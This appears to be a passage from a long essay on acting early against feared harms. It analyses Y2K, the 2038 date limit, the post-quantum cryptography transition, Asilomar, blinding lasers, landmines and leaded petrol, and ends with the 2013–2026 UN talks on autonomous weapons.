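Chips in lifts, pumps and signals were behind most of the frightening predictions, because nobody could reprogram them all before the deadline. Once that fear had gone, the remaining problem was mostly in business software, where people could often correct a wrong bill or pay someone by hand. Quiggin complains that the response did not shrink with the problem, and I think this is one of his best points.

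A few hundred tests of randomly chosen chips, published early, would have shown that the estimated average of 2 percent faulty was much too high. If 2 percent had been faulty, a random sample of 300 would have contained no faulty chips only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 300). But these tests would not have shown that a particular factory was safe. Kraft found faults in about 0.4 percent of its programmable controllers, a rate hundreds of times the final average. Controllers were more likely to use dates than chips in general, so owners of dangerous machinery still had to check their own.

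### How much a quiet night can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to explain why both sides claimed victory on 1 January. Suppose the danger was either serious, meaning that unrepaired systems would have caused major disruption, or slight. Then

*P*(serious | quiet) = *P*(quiet | serious) × *P*(serious) ÷ *P*(quiet)

where *P*(serious) is how likely you thought a serious danger was beforehand, and *P*(serious | quiet) is how likely you should think it after a quiet night. *P*(quiet) is the overall chance of a quiet night, counting both possibilities.

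Take someone who begins undecided, at 50 percent. If the danger was slight, a quiet night was nearly certain, say 99 percent. If it was serious but the country had made thorough repairs, a quiet night was still likely, say 90 percent. The answer is 0.90 × 0.50 ÷ (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.50), or about 48 percent. The quiet night has moved our undecided person by only two points. With less repair, the same night is more informative:

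| Repairs in the country | Chance of a quiet night if the danger was serious | Chance if it was slight | Belief in a serious danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Late and partial | 60% | 99% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 99% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A quiet night in the United States or Britain is almost no evidence of whether the danger was serious, because both sides expected one. They expected different things in a country that had done nothing, so a quiet night there is much better evidence.

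This is why so much of the argument is about Italy. Quiggin puts it in the bottom row, but based on the spending figures it belongs in the middle one. A second quiet country also adds less evidence than the first, because countries bought software from the same suppliers and benefited from the same patches. Two countries from the bottom row would lower the belief to about 4 percent only if they were independent.

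### The threat, the critical systems and the bill

"Was Y2K real?" usually means several questions at once, and they have different answers.

Y2K was a real threat to business software. For years, programs had been failing when they processed dates after 1999, and some kept failing even after attempts to fix them. But a general collapse was very probably never a real threat, because chips rarely failed and companies depended on one another's computers less tightly than people had feared. Thomas, who defends the repairs, also says that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the danger.

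Repairing critical systems in advance was right, and few people dispute it. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that systems such as satellite navigation needed fixing and that programmers in large organisations had good reason to see their work as a success. He objects to the rest of the effort. He was on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and it received advice to check even its microwave ovens. One commenter, who had written software for medical laboratories in the late 1990s, replied that his team found faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients. He said a stoppage would have left a backlog of urgent tests on samples that do not keep.

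Total spending was probably too high. The cost test from the start of this subject shows why the same repair can make sense for one owner and not another. Suppose a shop has a 10 percent chance that its accounts program will fail, and a failure would cost $3,000 to fix. It should not pay a consultant $1,000 to remove an expected loss of $300. A supermarket chain with a 50 percent chance of losing $80 million in sales should pay $20 million to remove an expected loss of $40 million. Auditors and lawyers pressed both kinds of business to pay.

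The Senate committee judged the spending "justified" because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 had made the risk of doing nothing look too dire. That is a fair way to judge the decisions of 1998, but it doesn't settle whether organisations should have cut back in mid-1999, when better evidence was coming in. The committee was also partly judging its own advice, since it had spent two years urging people to prepare.

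Some of the money also paid for work other than fixing dates. Many organisations got their first full list of their computer systems. The Department of Defense, for example, had not known how many critical systems it had.

Researchers could have studied the spending properly by comparing similar organisations that had spent different amounts, but nobody seems to have done so on any scale. Quiggin notes that Australia's report on its estimated A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long. He suggests that large precautionary programmes should have an official sceptic, like the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, and a serious evaluation afterwards. Both would have cost very little compared with the repairs.

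### The date limit of 2038

Another date limit is just over eleven years away. Unix, an operating system whose descendants run most servers and many devices, counts time in seconds from the start of 1970. Many older programs store that count in 32 binary digits, one of which shows whether it is positive or negative, so the count cannot go above 2,147,483,647. It will reach that number at 03:14:07 Greenwich time on 19 January 2038. One second later it will jump to a large negative number, which these programs will read as a date in December 1901.

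The usual repair is to store the time in 64 bits, which lasts about 290 billion years. A programmer of embedded systems who replied to Quiggin's post said he was already making this change. On some machines he instead used the 32nd bit for counting rather than for the sign, which is easier but only lasts until 2106.

The year 2038 problem resembles Y2K in most ways. The date is known in advance, and owners can test a machine by setting its clock forward. Programs that calculate future dates fail first. For example, a program handling 30-year loans would have reached the limit in 2008.

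In 2000 the Senate committee did not expect 2038 to cause "pervasive problems", partly because Y2K had made people so aware of dates. That was reasonable at the time, but awareness fades, and a programmer who was 30 when 2000 began will be 68 in 2038. The machines most likely to cause trouble are those that owners install and forget, such as controllers in factories and buildings. It is unclear how many of them still need repair.

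### Replacing encryption without knowing the deadline

A much larger replacement is under way in encryption. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check the bank's identity. The common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard for both.

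The old and new systems have to work together, as they did in the switch to four-digit years, so each owner depends on suppliers and partners. In 2017 Thomas named encryption as one of the modern world's single points of failure. He also worried that computer security had no deadline to make anyone hurry.

Governments have tried to set a deadline. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its timetable in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and stop allowing them under its standards after 2035, with earlier targets of 2030 and 2031 for federal agencies (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

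Within six weeks that timetable looked too slow. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but did not say which methods were affected. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* reported no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for industry and government to upgrade quickly. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed a faster move the same day.

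The next day NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with the systems most at risk. It also wants to reconsider how long the old methods will remain adequate. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST has promised a more aggressive timetable soon.

No official could move the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000. The real deadline for encryption is the day somebody can break it, and nobody knows when that is. It could be decades away, or an attacker could be the first to break it and keep that secret. Owners of encrypted systems cannot set a clock forward to see what fails, and they may not see early failures like the rejected bank cards and crashed contract systems that persuaded managers in the 1990s.

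For some secrets, the deadline has already passed. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a hospital sends a record in 2034 using the old encryption, and the patient wants it to stay private for 25 years, it is safe only if nobody who has copied it can break that encryption before 2059. Fix on failure cannot protect such a record, because new encryption does nothing for messages that someone has already copied.

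The replacement could also be faulty. Schneier points out that the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the type of mathematical problem behind some of NIST's new standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break those standards and would need vastly more computation than known attacks. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving off the old methods, because they would fall to far smaller quantum computers. It also advises building systems in which engineers can quickly swap one method for another. Y2K programmers lacked roughly this ability when they found two-digit years scattered through 50,000 programs.

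Soghoian fears a "Y2K-style upgrade" without the years of planning and testing. The Pentagon's satellite failure is a small example of the damage a bad repair can do. But an organisation that waits for a firm date may still be waiting when its encryption is broken. It is probably sensible to start with secrets that must last for decades and systems that take years to replace, and to leave enough time for testing.

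## Comparing the cases: what made early action possible

The biologists, diplomats and programmers all acted before the harm they feared had happened on a serious scale, but they had little else in common. People who hope to do the same for AI would like to know what helped them. Katja Grace studied one case in detail in 2015, and AI Impacts briefly surveyed twenty in 2020.

### Grace's comparison with AI safety

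Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, to learn whether people preparing for the dangers of AI were attempting something unrealistically ambitious. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features that make such work look unlikely to succeed and checked whether Asilomar had them.

| Feature | Did Asilomar have it? | AI safety work in 2015 |
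|---|---|---|
| A novel danger | Partly. The organisms would be new, but gloves and quarantine would still help against a new disease | More novel |
| Little concern among leading scientists | No. Three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes | AI researchers rarely led it |
| A complex prediction | Yes. People relied on intuition and speculation across several fields | Similar |
| A solution useful only against this danger | Mostly. Better laboratory safety was the exception | Too varied to compare |
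| Little feedback | Yes. Nobody could take back an escaped organism | Similar |
| Action at least fifteen years ahead | No. Laboratories were about to do the experiments | Mostly yes |

She concluded that the two efforts were alike in many ways but differed in how many leading scientists were worried and, most of all, in timing. Asilomar therefore shows that people can act on a speculative danger nobody has seen, but not that they can do so fifteen years early while most experts are unconvinced.

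Grace also found no sign that anyone had prepared for recombinant DNA years in advance. Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted the easy method of joining DNA, and thought he would have heard if someone had. This is mildly encouraging, because it means a field can respond quickly without years of preparation. The biologists could, however, borrow methods from other laboratories that already knew how to handle dangerous germs.

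Her conclusion about feedback describes February 1975 better than the years that followed, when the NIH funded safety tests in mice. How much feedback people get depends partly on whether someone funds the tests that provide it.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts used nearly the same features and added the severity of the threat. Berger had proposed the original criteria, so the two studies are less independent than they look. The researcher, Rick Korzekwa, found his cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for good leads. He weighted the criteria like this:

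| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 |
| Little feedback | 10 |
| Complexity of the prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | 3 |
| Severity | 2 |
| Little scientific concern | 2 |
| Specificity of the solution | 2 |

The weights add up to 44, and the first two criteria make up 68 percent of that. Cases scored 2.75 on timing if there was no advance warning and 7.1 if there were ten years' warning. Timing has a weight of 20, so going from no warning to ten years' warning adds (7.1 − 2.75) × 20 ÷ 44, or about two points, to a case's overall score.

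The timing of the danger considered at Asilomar is open to interpretation. AI Impacts grouped it with dangers that could have struck immediately but were so unlikely in any one year that a reasonable person would expect them at least a decade later. Grace found that the organisers were thinking about experiments that were already planned. The choice between these readings could change Asilomar's score by more than the 1.54 points between it and the highest score in the survey, Szilárd's.

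Asilomar and Y2K had almost the same average score but opposite strengths. Programmers had decades of warning about Y2K and plenty of feedback, while biologists had very little of either. AI Impacts also notes that Y2K was easy to address even for people who started late. But those people depended on tools that others had already paid for.

Korzekwa called his ratings "highly subjective". He gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one was on average 80 percent above the low one. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score, so even the order of the list is unreliable.

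The survey found no clear case of people acting decades ahead without feedback. Hurricane Katrina, for example, looked like a one-off, but people preparing for it could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI will get some too, or AI may be an unusual problem that people have to get right the first time. Twenty brief case studies aren't enough to tell which is right.

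Both studies began with what makes preparing for AI difficult, so a list of what makes early action possible has to come from the cases.

### Eight candidate conditions

The histories of recombinant DNA, blinding lasers and Y2K suggest eight conditions that could plausibly help people act early:

1. **Concrete evidence.** An early failure, a test result or a working prototype lets people see how the harm would come about.
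2. **A narrow danger.** People can name the experiment, weapon or fault they are worried about and leave everything around it alone.
3. **Few actors, or actors who bear their own losses.** A small group can reach an agreement and notice who breaks it. A large group may not need an agreement if everyone who neglects the problem suffers for it.
4. **A low cost of restraint.** People give up something they can do without, or can replace.
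5. **Trusted insiders who raise the alarm.** They understand the technology, and nobody can dismiss them as opponents of it.
6. **An existing forum or funder with leverage.** Building a new institution takes years, and someone has to be able to apply pressure.
7. **A deadline or an imminent product.** Without one, there is always something more urgent to do.
8. **Rules that people can loosen.** Strict rules are easier to accept if they will relax when the evidence is reassuring.

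| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Blinding lasers | Y2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete evidence | Partly: the technique worked, but nobody was known to be ill | Yes: rangefinder accidents and prototypes | Yes: early failures and clock tests |
| Narrow danger | Yes: two types of experiment | Yes: lasers designed to blind | Yes: two-digit years |
| Few actors, or own losses | Yes: a small field, with its own staff exposed first | Partly: few developers, but the victims would be enemy soldiers | Yes: millions of owners, who would bear much of the loss |
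| Low cost of restraint | Yes: about seven months' delay to some experiments | Yes: a weapon of doubtful use | No: about $100 billion in the United States alone |
| Trusted insiders | Yes: leading biologists | Mostly no: Sweden and the ICRC | Yes: programmers, though managers ignored them for years |
| Forum or funder | Yes: the NIH | Yes: the CCW review conference | Yes: auditors, regulators and big customers |
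| Deadline or product | Yes: laboratories were planning the experiments | Yes: one laser on sale, another near production | Yes: 1 January 2000 |
| Rules that can loosen | Yes: frequent revisions | No: a permanent ban | Not relevant: nobody wanted to undo a repair |

Only three conditions clearly hold in every case: the danger was narrow, an institution had leverage, and something was imminent. Whether some of the other conditions hold is a matter of judgement. Ratnasabapathy named eight countries doing research on blinding lasers in 1995, a small group by the standards of diplomacy, but any of the conference's member countries could have blocked the ban. Giving up the weapon was a small sacrifice, partly because armies could keep their other lasers. Doswald-Beck adds that some countries were already introducing eye-safe rangefinders.

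Some of these efforts succeeded without meeting every condition. Outsiders won the laser ban, so insiders are helpful but not essential. The ICRC made up for being an outsider by consulting experts, which took years. Y2K shows that people will spend a great deal if they expect to lose more by doing nothing. The fourth condition might therefore be better stated as requiring that the people who bear the burden of restraint would lose more without it.

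Fear of lawsuits also made the scientists at Asilomar want clear rules and pushed companies to fix their computers before Y2K. But in Vienna, the fear that soldiers might face war crimes charges weakened the treaty on blinding lasers. Liability seems to encourage early action when acting reduces a person's legal risk, and to hinder it when a new rule would add to that risk.

Commercial pressure may be another factor. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now because research fields are bigger, with more intense competition and commercial pressure. Berg advises publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies get involved, although companies did follow the guidelines in his own field, recombinant DNA.

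### What changed before people acted

In each case somebody gave a warning that led to no action, and people acted a few years or decades later. Comparing these two moments within each case is more informative than comparing biologists with programmers, because much of the background stays the same.

The danger from blinding lasers was as narrow in the 1970s, when Sweden first objected to them, as it was in 1995, and the weapons were no more useful. But by 1995 campaigners had evidence and a conference to take it to, and products were close to sale. Similarly, programmers understood the Y2K fault by the 1970s, but most companies acted only when records were failing, the date was close and auditors were asking questions.

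In biology the warning itself changed, from Beckwith's general alarm about genetics in 1969 to Pollack's objection to one experiment in 1971.

People in these cases acted when there was also concrete evidence, pressure from an institution, and little time left. A clearly defined danger, restraint that required little sacrifice, and knowledgeable insiders were not enough alone. The first three conditions tended to arrive together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Because they are also signs that it is getting late, someone who waits for all of them may still act before the harm, but probably not decades before it.

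### Landmines at the same conference

The Vienna conference of 1995 was mainly about landmines, and it failed on that subject. Comparing landmines with blinding lasers is a good test of the list because the same countries negotiated on both, under the same president and during the same three weeks.

Mines met several of the conditions for action much better than blinding lasers did. Their danger was already beyond dispute. The United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995) reported that mines killed 36 people and wounded 243 in Cambodia alone while the delegates were meeting. Mine victims gave the conference president petitions with 1.7 million signatures. When the talks resumed in January, Peter Herby of the ICRC said each year of delay would bring 24,000 new victims. The United Nations' *Resumed Session of Review Conference on Conventional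 Weapons* (1996) reported that armies and other fighters were laying another 2.5 million mines a year, and that removing a mine cost up to $1,000. Clearing one year's mines could therefore cost as much as $2.5 billion.

The delegates came close to agreeing on several questions that had looked difficult, such as whether to cover civil wars and how far to limit transfers. They got stuck on technical requirements for the mines themselves:

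- The president's draft would have banned anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, with up to eight years to comply. China wanted to exempt any that destroyed themselves, and India wanted to promise only to comply "as soon as feasible".
- The draft also required 95 percent of the anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup to disable the rest. Russia proposed 90 percent, and up to 15 years to comply.

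Under the Russian figure, 10,000 of every 100,000 mines could survive the first month, compared with 5,000 under the draft. Countries argued over such details because they already owned the mines. According to the United Nations account, they "sought loopholes that would allow them to continue using technologies" that they made or held in large numbers. By contrast, hardly any country had a stock of blinding lasers to protect.

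The comparison between mines and lasers isn't perfect. The text on mines was much longer and more technical, and negotiators may have found lasers easier partly because fewer people were watching. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the burden of restraint matters a lot. The case against mines had better evidence, more publicity and most of the conference's time, but this wasn't enough to overcome the burden of replacing or giving up weapons that armies relied on. Mines also illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, since they were already in arsenals around the world by the time the harm was obvious.

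In May 1996 the conference agreed on a weak text. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, notes that countries could keep using undetectable mines for a grace period that might exceed ten years, and doubts that the required changes would save many people. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe "widespread dismay" at the result. This dismay led to the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines completely. Its supporters negotiated outside the CCW so that no single country could block them, and went ahead without the biggest military powers. A weapon in heavy use can therefore still be banned, but this ban came after a great deal of harm.

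### The warning about leaded petrol

A useful list should also explain why some early warnings fail. American scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began adding it, and what followed looks at first much like Asilomar.

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. That October the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* that petrol stations began selling the fuel in February 1923.

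In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and made 35 others seriously ill. New York City and several states banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, brought industry, scientists and trade unions to a one-day conference. At the end the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, announced it was suspending sales while a committee of leading experts investigated. Production stopped for more than nine months, slightly longer than the biologists' moratorium.

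The committee had about seven months to report. It studied 252 men, of whom 134 drove cars on leaded petrol or worked in garages that handled it, and found no good grounds for a ban. The study was far too small to be reassuring. If the fuel had poisoned one man in 500, a group of 134 would still have had about a 76 percent chance of containing no cases (0.998 to the power of 134). The study also left out children, who are most sensitive to lead.

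The committee knew its evidence was limited. It warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research, but the government never did this research. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation paid for all the studies for the next 40 years. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. By then it had done enormous harm. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths to it.

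Leaded petrol met several of the conditions. The danger came from a single additive sold by one company, workers had died, and the Surgeon General had called a conference. The case also differed from Asilomar in some important ways.

An early failure helps only if it shows how the larger harm would happen, and the factory poisonings from tetraethyl lead did not. The workers had absorbed it in concentrated form, and the companies could answer that drivers would never meet it in that form and that the workers had been careless. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also, as few people knew, a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of sales would have produced some poisonings if the fuel were dangerous. That argument might work for a fast poison, but lead builds up slowly. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in a speech that April that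 the poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before anyone noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

The people who controlled the technology would not bear most of the losses, so the third condition, as stated, is too broad. A few companies can coordinate to resist a rule as easily as a few scientists can agree on one. Berg's own staff would have been the first to ingest his bacteria, which probably helped the scientists agree.

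The insiders also behaved very differently. Midgley had suffered from lead poisoning, yet he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to convince them it was safe. Hayhurst privately agreed that lead had no place in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Most of the public criticism came from people such as Henderson and Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, who had no influence inside the companies.

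It is harder to judge what giving up leaded petrol would have cost. Needleman and Gee describe blends of petrol and alcohol that also prevented knocking. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on one of these blends, and he praised the fuel. After the company invested in lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed. But alcohol made from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon, so replacing lead may have been harder than it looks now.

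Finally, the experts at Asilomar began with strict rules and planned to relax them, whereas the petrol committee allowed the fuel and hoped somebody would keep checking it. Biologists wanted fewer restrictions, so they had a good reason to want the safety tests done. The Ethyl Corporation could already sell its product, so more evidence could only hurt the company. It is therefore probably more useful to start with strict rules that can be loosened than to promise to tighten rules later.

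Decades afterwards, the geochemist Clair Patterson campaigned successfully against leaded petrol. AI Impacts gave his campaign 3.74, one of its lowest scores, because he was fighting a harm that already existed.

### Why three cases cannot settle it

All three main cases were chosen because people acted, so comparing them can't reveal what separates success from failure. A condition that appears in all three may also appear in nearly every warning, including the ones everybody ignored. A condition is sufficient for early action if people act whenever it is present, and necessary if they never act without it. Checking that a condition is necessary would take far more than three cases.

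Coincidence could also produce much of the pattern. Suppose none of the eight conditions makes a difference and each is present in half of all warnings. The chance that a given condition is present in all three successes is then 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, so on average one of the eight would be present in all three by luck. If each is present in 70 percent of warnings, the average rises to 2.7, close to the three in the table above.

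The list also came from the same cases it is checked against in the table, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. Several answers are "partly", which gives whoever fills in the table a lot of freedom. In her own study, Grace cautioned that Asilomar was a single data point, and that the actions she examined probably looked effective because people had picked them out afterwards as important.

The landmine case shows that evidence, publicity and a forum are not enough for quick agreement, and the leaded petrol case shows that a voluntary halt and an expert committee are not enough to prevent harm. These conclusions are firmer than any drawn from the table, because one clear counterexample can refute a claim that a set of conditions always works. But both failures were chosen because they make a useful contrast, so they can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail.

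Another problem is that the list concerns what gets people to act, and acting early isn't always wise. More cases of the same kind would not solve this. Researchers did not find the feared danger from recombinant DNA, and many companies spent too much on Y2K. An imaginary danger could meet most of the conditions if it was narrow and easy to avoid and respected scientists warned of it.

Larger collections of cases exist, but most share the bias of starting from examples of restraint. AI Impacts' Resisted Technological Temptations Project looks for people who passed up a valuable technology because of harms that would mostly fall on others, which did not happen with leaded petrol. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on the project's studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Verfassungsblog's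 *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a "surprising array" of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. These collections are good evidence that restraint is possible, but they can't show how likely it is.

In a better study, researchers would collect every serious warning about a new technology from, say, 1950 to 1990, and have people who don't know the outcomes score each one on conditions like these. They could then see which conditions were more common among the warnings that led to action and, separately, which dangers turned out to be real. The hardest part would be finding warnings that have been forgotten.

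## Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026: testing the laser precedent

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its pilot picks the target. Countries first discussed autonomous weapons in the UN Human Rights Council and have discussed them in the CCW since 2013 (International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 2022). In November 2015, a campaign group and a legal scholar drew opposite lessons from the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Neither knew how the talks would turn out, so their disagreement tests the laser precedent with little hindsight.

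### Five parallels and their problems

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum for CCW delegates, urged countries to ban "fully autonomous weapons" in advance, as they had banned blinding lasers. It argued that both weapons offended the public conscience, endangered civilians and were likely to spread. It also argued that in both cases a ban would clarify the law without restricting legitimate technology.

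Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons had little in common. She drew on her own study of past bans and Watts's work on which weapons governments will limit to list twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

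In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) built on both studies, arguing that a limit's success depends on how much governments want it and how feasible it is. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. A limit is more feasible if the rule is clear, armies can comply with it, each side can see whether the others do, and only a few countries need to agree.

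Human Rights Watch based its argument about conscience on the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war dating from 1899. The clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The European Parliament used similar language about deliberate blinding in 1995. Human Rights Watch thinks letting a machine decide to kill is just as offensive, since a machine has no compassion to hold it back.

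Crootof accepts that people find autonomous weapons frightening. But the case against blinding lasers was about the injury, which doctors could describe and the ICRC could illustrate with old photographs of gassed soldiers. Autonomous weapons mostly deliver ordinary bullets and explosives, so their victims' injuries look like those from other weapons. The moral objection may still be right, but it is harder to show in a picture.

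Human Rights Watch warned that a machine would struggle to tell civilians from fighters, or to judge whether an attack was worth the civilian deaths it would cause. Crootof answered that armies can use autonomous weapons discriminately. Both can be right, because the danger to civilians depends largely on the setting. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea will rarely endanger a civilian, while a drone that searches a town for armed men will do so constantly. This danger is therefore a better argument for banning some autonomous weapons than for banning all of them.

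The argument about proliferation is stronger than Crootof's list suggests. In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would be cheap enough to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The ICRC's experts had made a similar point about lasers in 1991, estimating that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth find that armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. A cheap weapon therefore gives governments a reason to want a ban, but it also makes the ban harder to maintain, because far more countries could build the weapon and would have to keep to the rules.

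The two sides were closest on the need for clearer law. In 1994 Sweden argued that a general principle is not enough to decide whether a particular new weapon is legal. At Vienna, India thought existing law forbade deliberate blinding and Argentina thought no treaty covered it, but both wanted a new rule. Crootof agrees that the law on autonomous weapons needs clarifying, partly because existing law may hold nobody responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully. Instead of a ban, she proposed a framework convention, with later protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

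Human Rights Watch argued that a ban would not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones, just as Protocol IV had not restricted laser rangefinders. Crootof replied that nobody had agreed where "fully" autonomous begins. When countries agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, by contrast, they knew exactly what they were giving up.

Scharre and Lamberth take a middle position. They compare AI to electricity and argue that a rule of "no AI" would lack the clarity of "no gas". A promise in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology would have been hopeless too, but countries did manage to restrict some of its products, such as exploding bullets. Countries could also restrict particular military uses of AI, as long as each rule was narrow.

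Human Rights Watch admitted that autonomous weapons were a broad class and could transform warfare, which nobody expected of blinding lasers. It concluded that a ban was "even more pressing". Crootof's best objection is that the urgency of a ban doesn't show whether armies would agree to one. Armies are much less willing to give up a weapon that could transform warfare, even though banning it is more important.

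### Thirteen years of talks

Human Rights Watch wanted the CCW to begin negotiations at the end of 2016 and finish a protocol within one or two years. Instead, the 2016 review conference set up a group of governmental experts. According to the United Nations (2025), countries told this group in 2023 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's chair introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on.

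Enthusiasm was greater outside the CCW. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026, and 164 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, the ICRC reports. But by September 2026 the United States and Russia were resisting in the expert group, and diplomats doubted that countries would agree on any rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

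The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and most of the countries there supported the idea. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

- On Monday, Russia held up the conference by blocking its agenda.
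- By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the 2023 mandate.
- On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework to which countries attach protocols.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised a treaty.
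- By 3.30 a.m., after Russia had objected to both phrases, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

Løvold is not neutral, because he works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the same result. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. It will then recommend whether the text should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

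Russia says existing law already governs these weapons. Jurist reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms to a binding treaty. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

It is a small step forward, because the group had been working on "elements" of an instrument since 2023 and now has to produce the instrument itself. The undecided legal status may also matter less than campaigners think. Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status has had little effect on whether countries keep to an arms agreement. Countries have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal promises. They consistently need a clear rule about what they may not do, so losing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" could do more damage than losing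 "negotiate".

### The same rule, with different results

Because the CCW decides by consensus, any of its 128 member countries can block an agreement. The same rule applied in 1995, but the United States had dropped its opposition to a laser ban three weeks before the Vienna conference, and no other country seems to have wanted blinding lasers enough to block the ban alone. Consensus also helped then, because the big military powers helped write the text and had less reason to reject it later.

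In 2026 two of those powers wanted to keep their options open, and they could do so without an outright veto by agreeing to more talks and insisting on weaker wording. There are no new rules while the talks continue, so a country that dislikes binding rules loses nothing by prolonging the talks. Supporters need everyone's agreement on the agenda, the mandate, the draft and its adoption, so an opponent can block new rules by holding out at any one of these stages.

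A large majority doesn't help under this rule. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. It also gives a worldwide total of 130, which must include countries outside the CCW. The group's director said only about a dozen countries opposed a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

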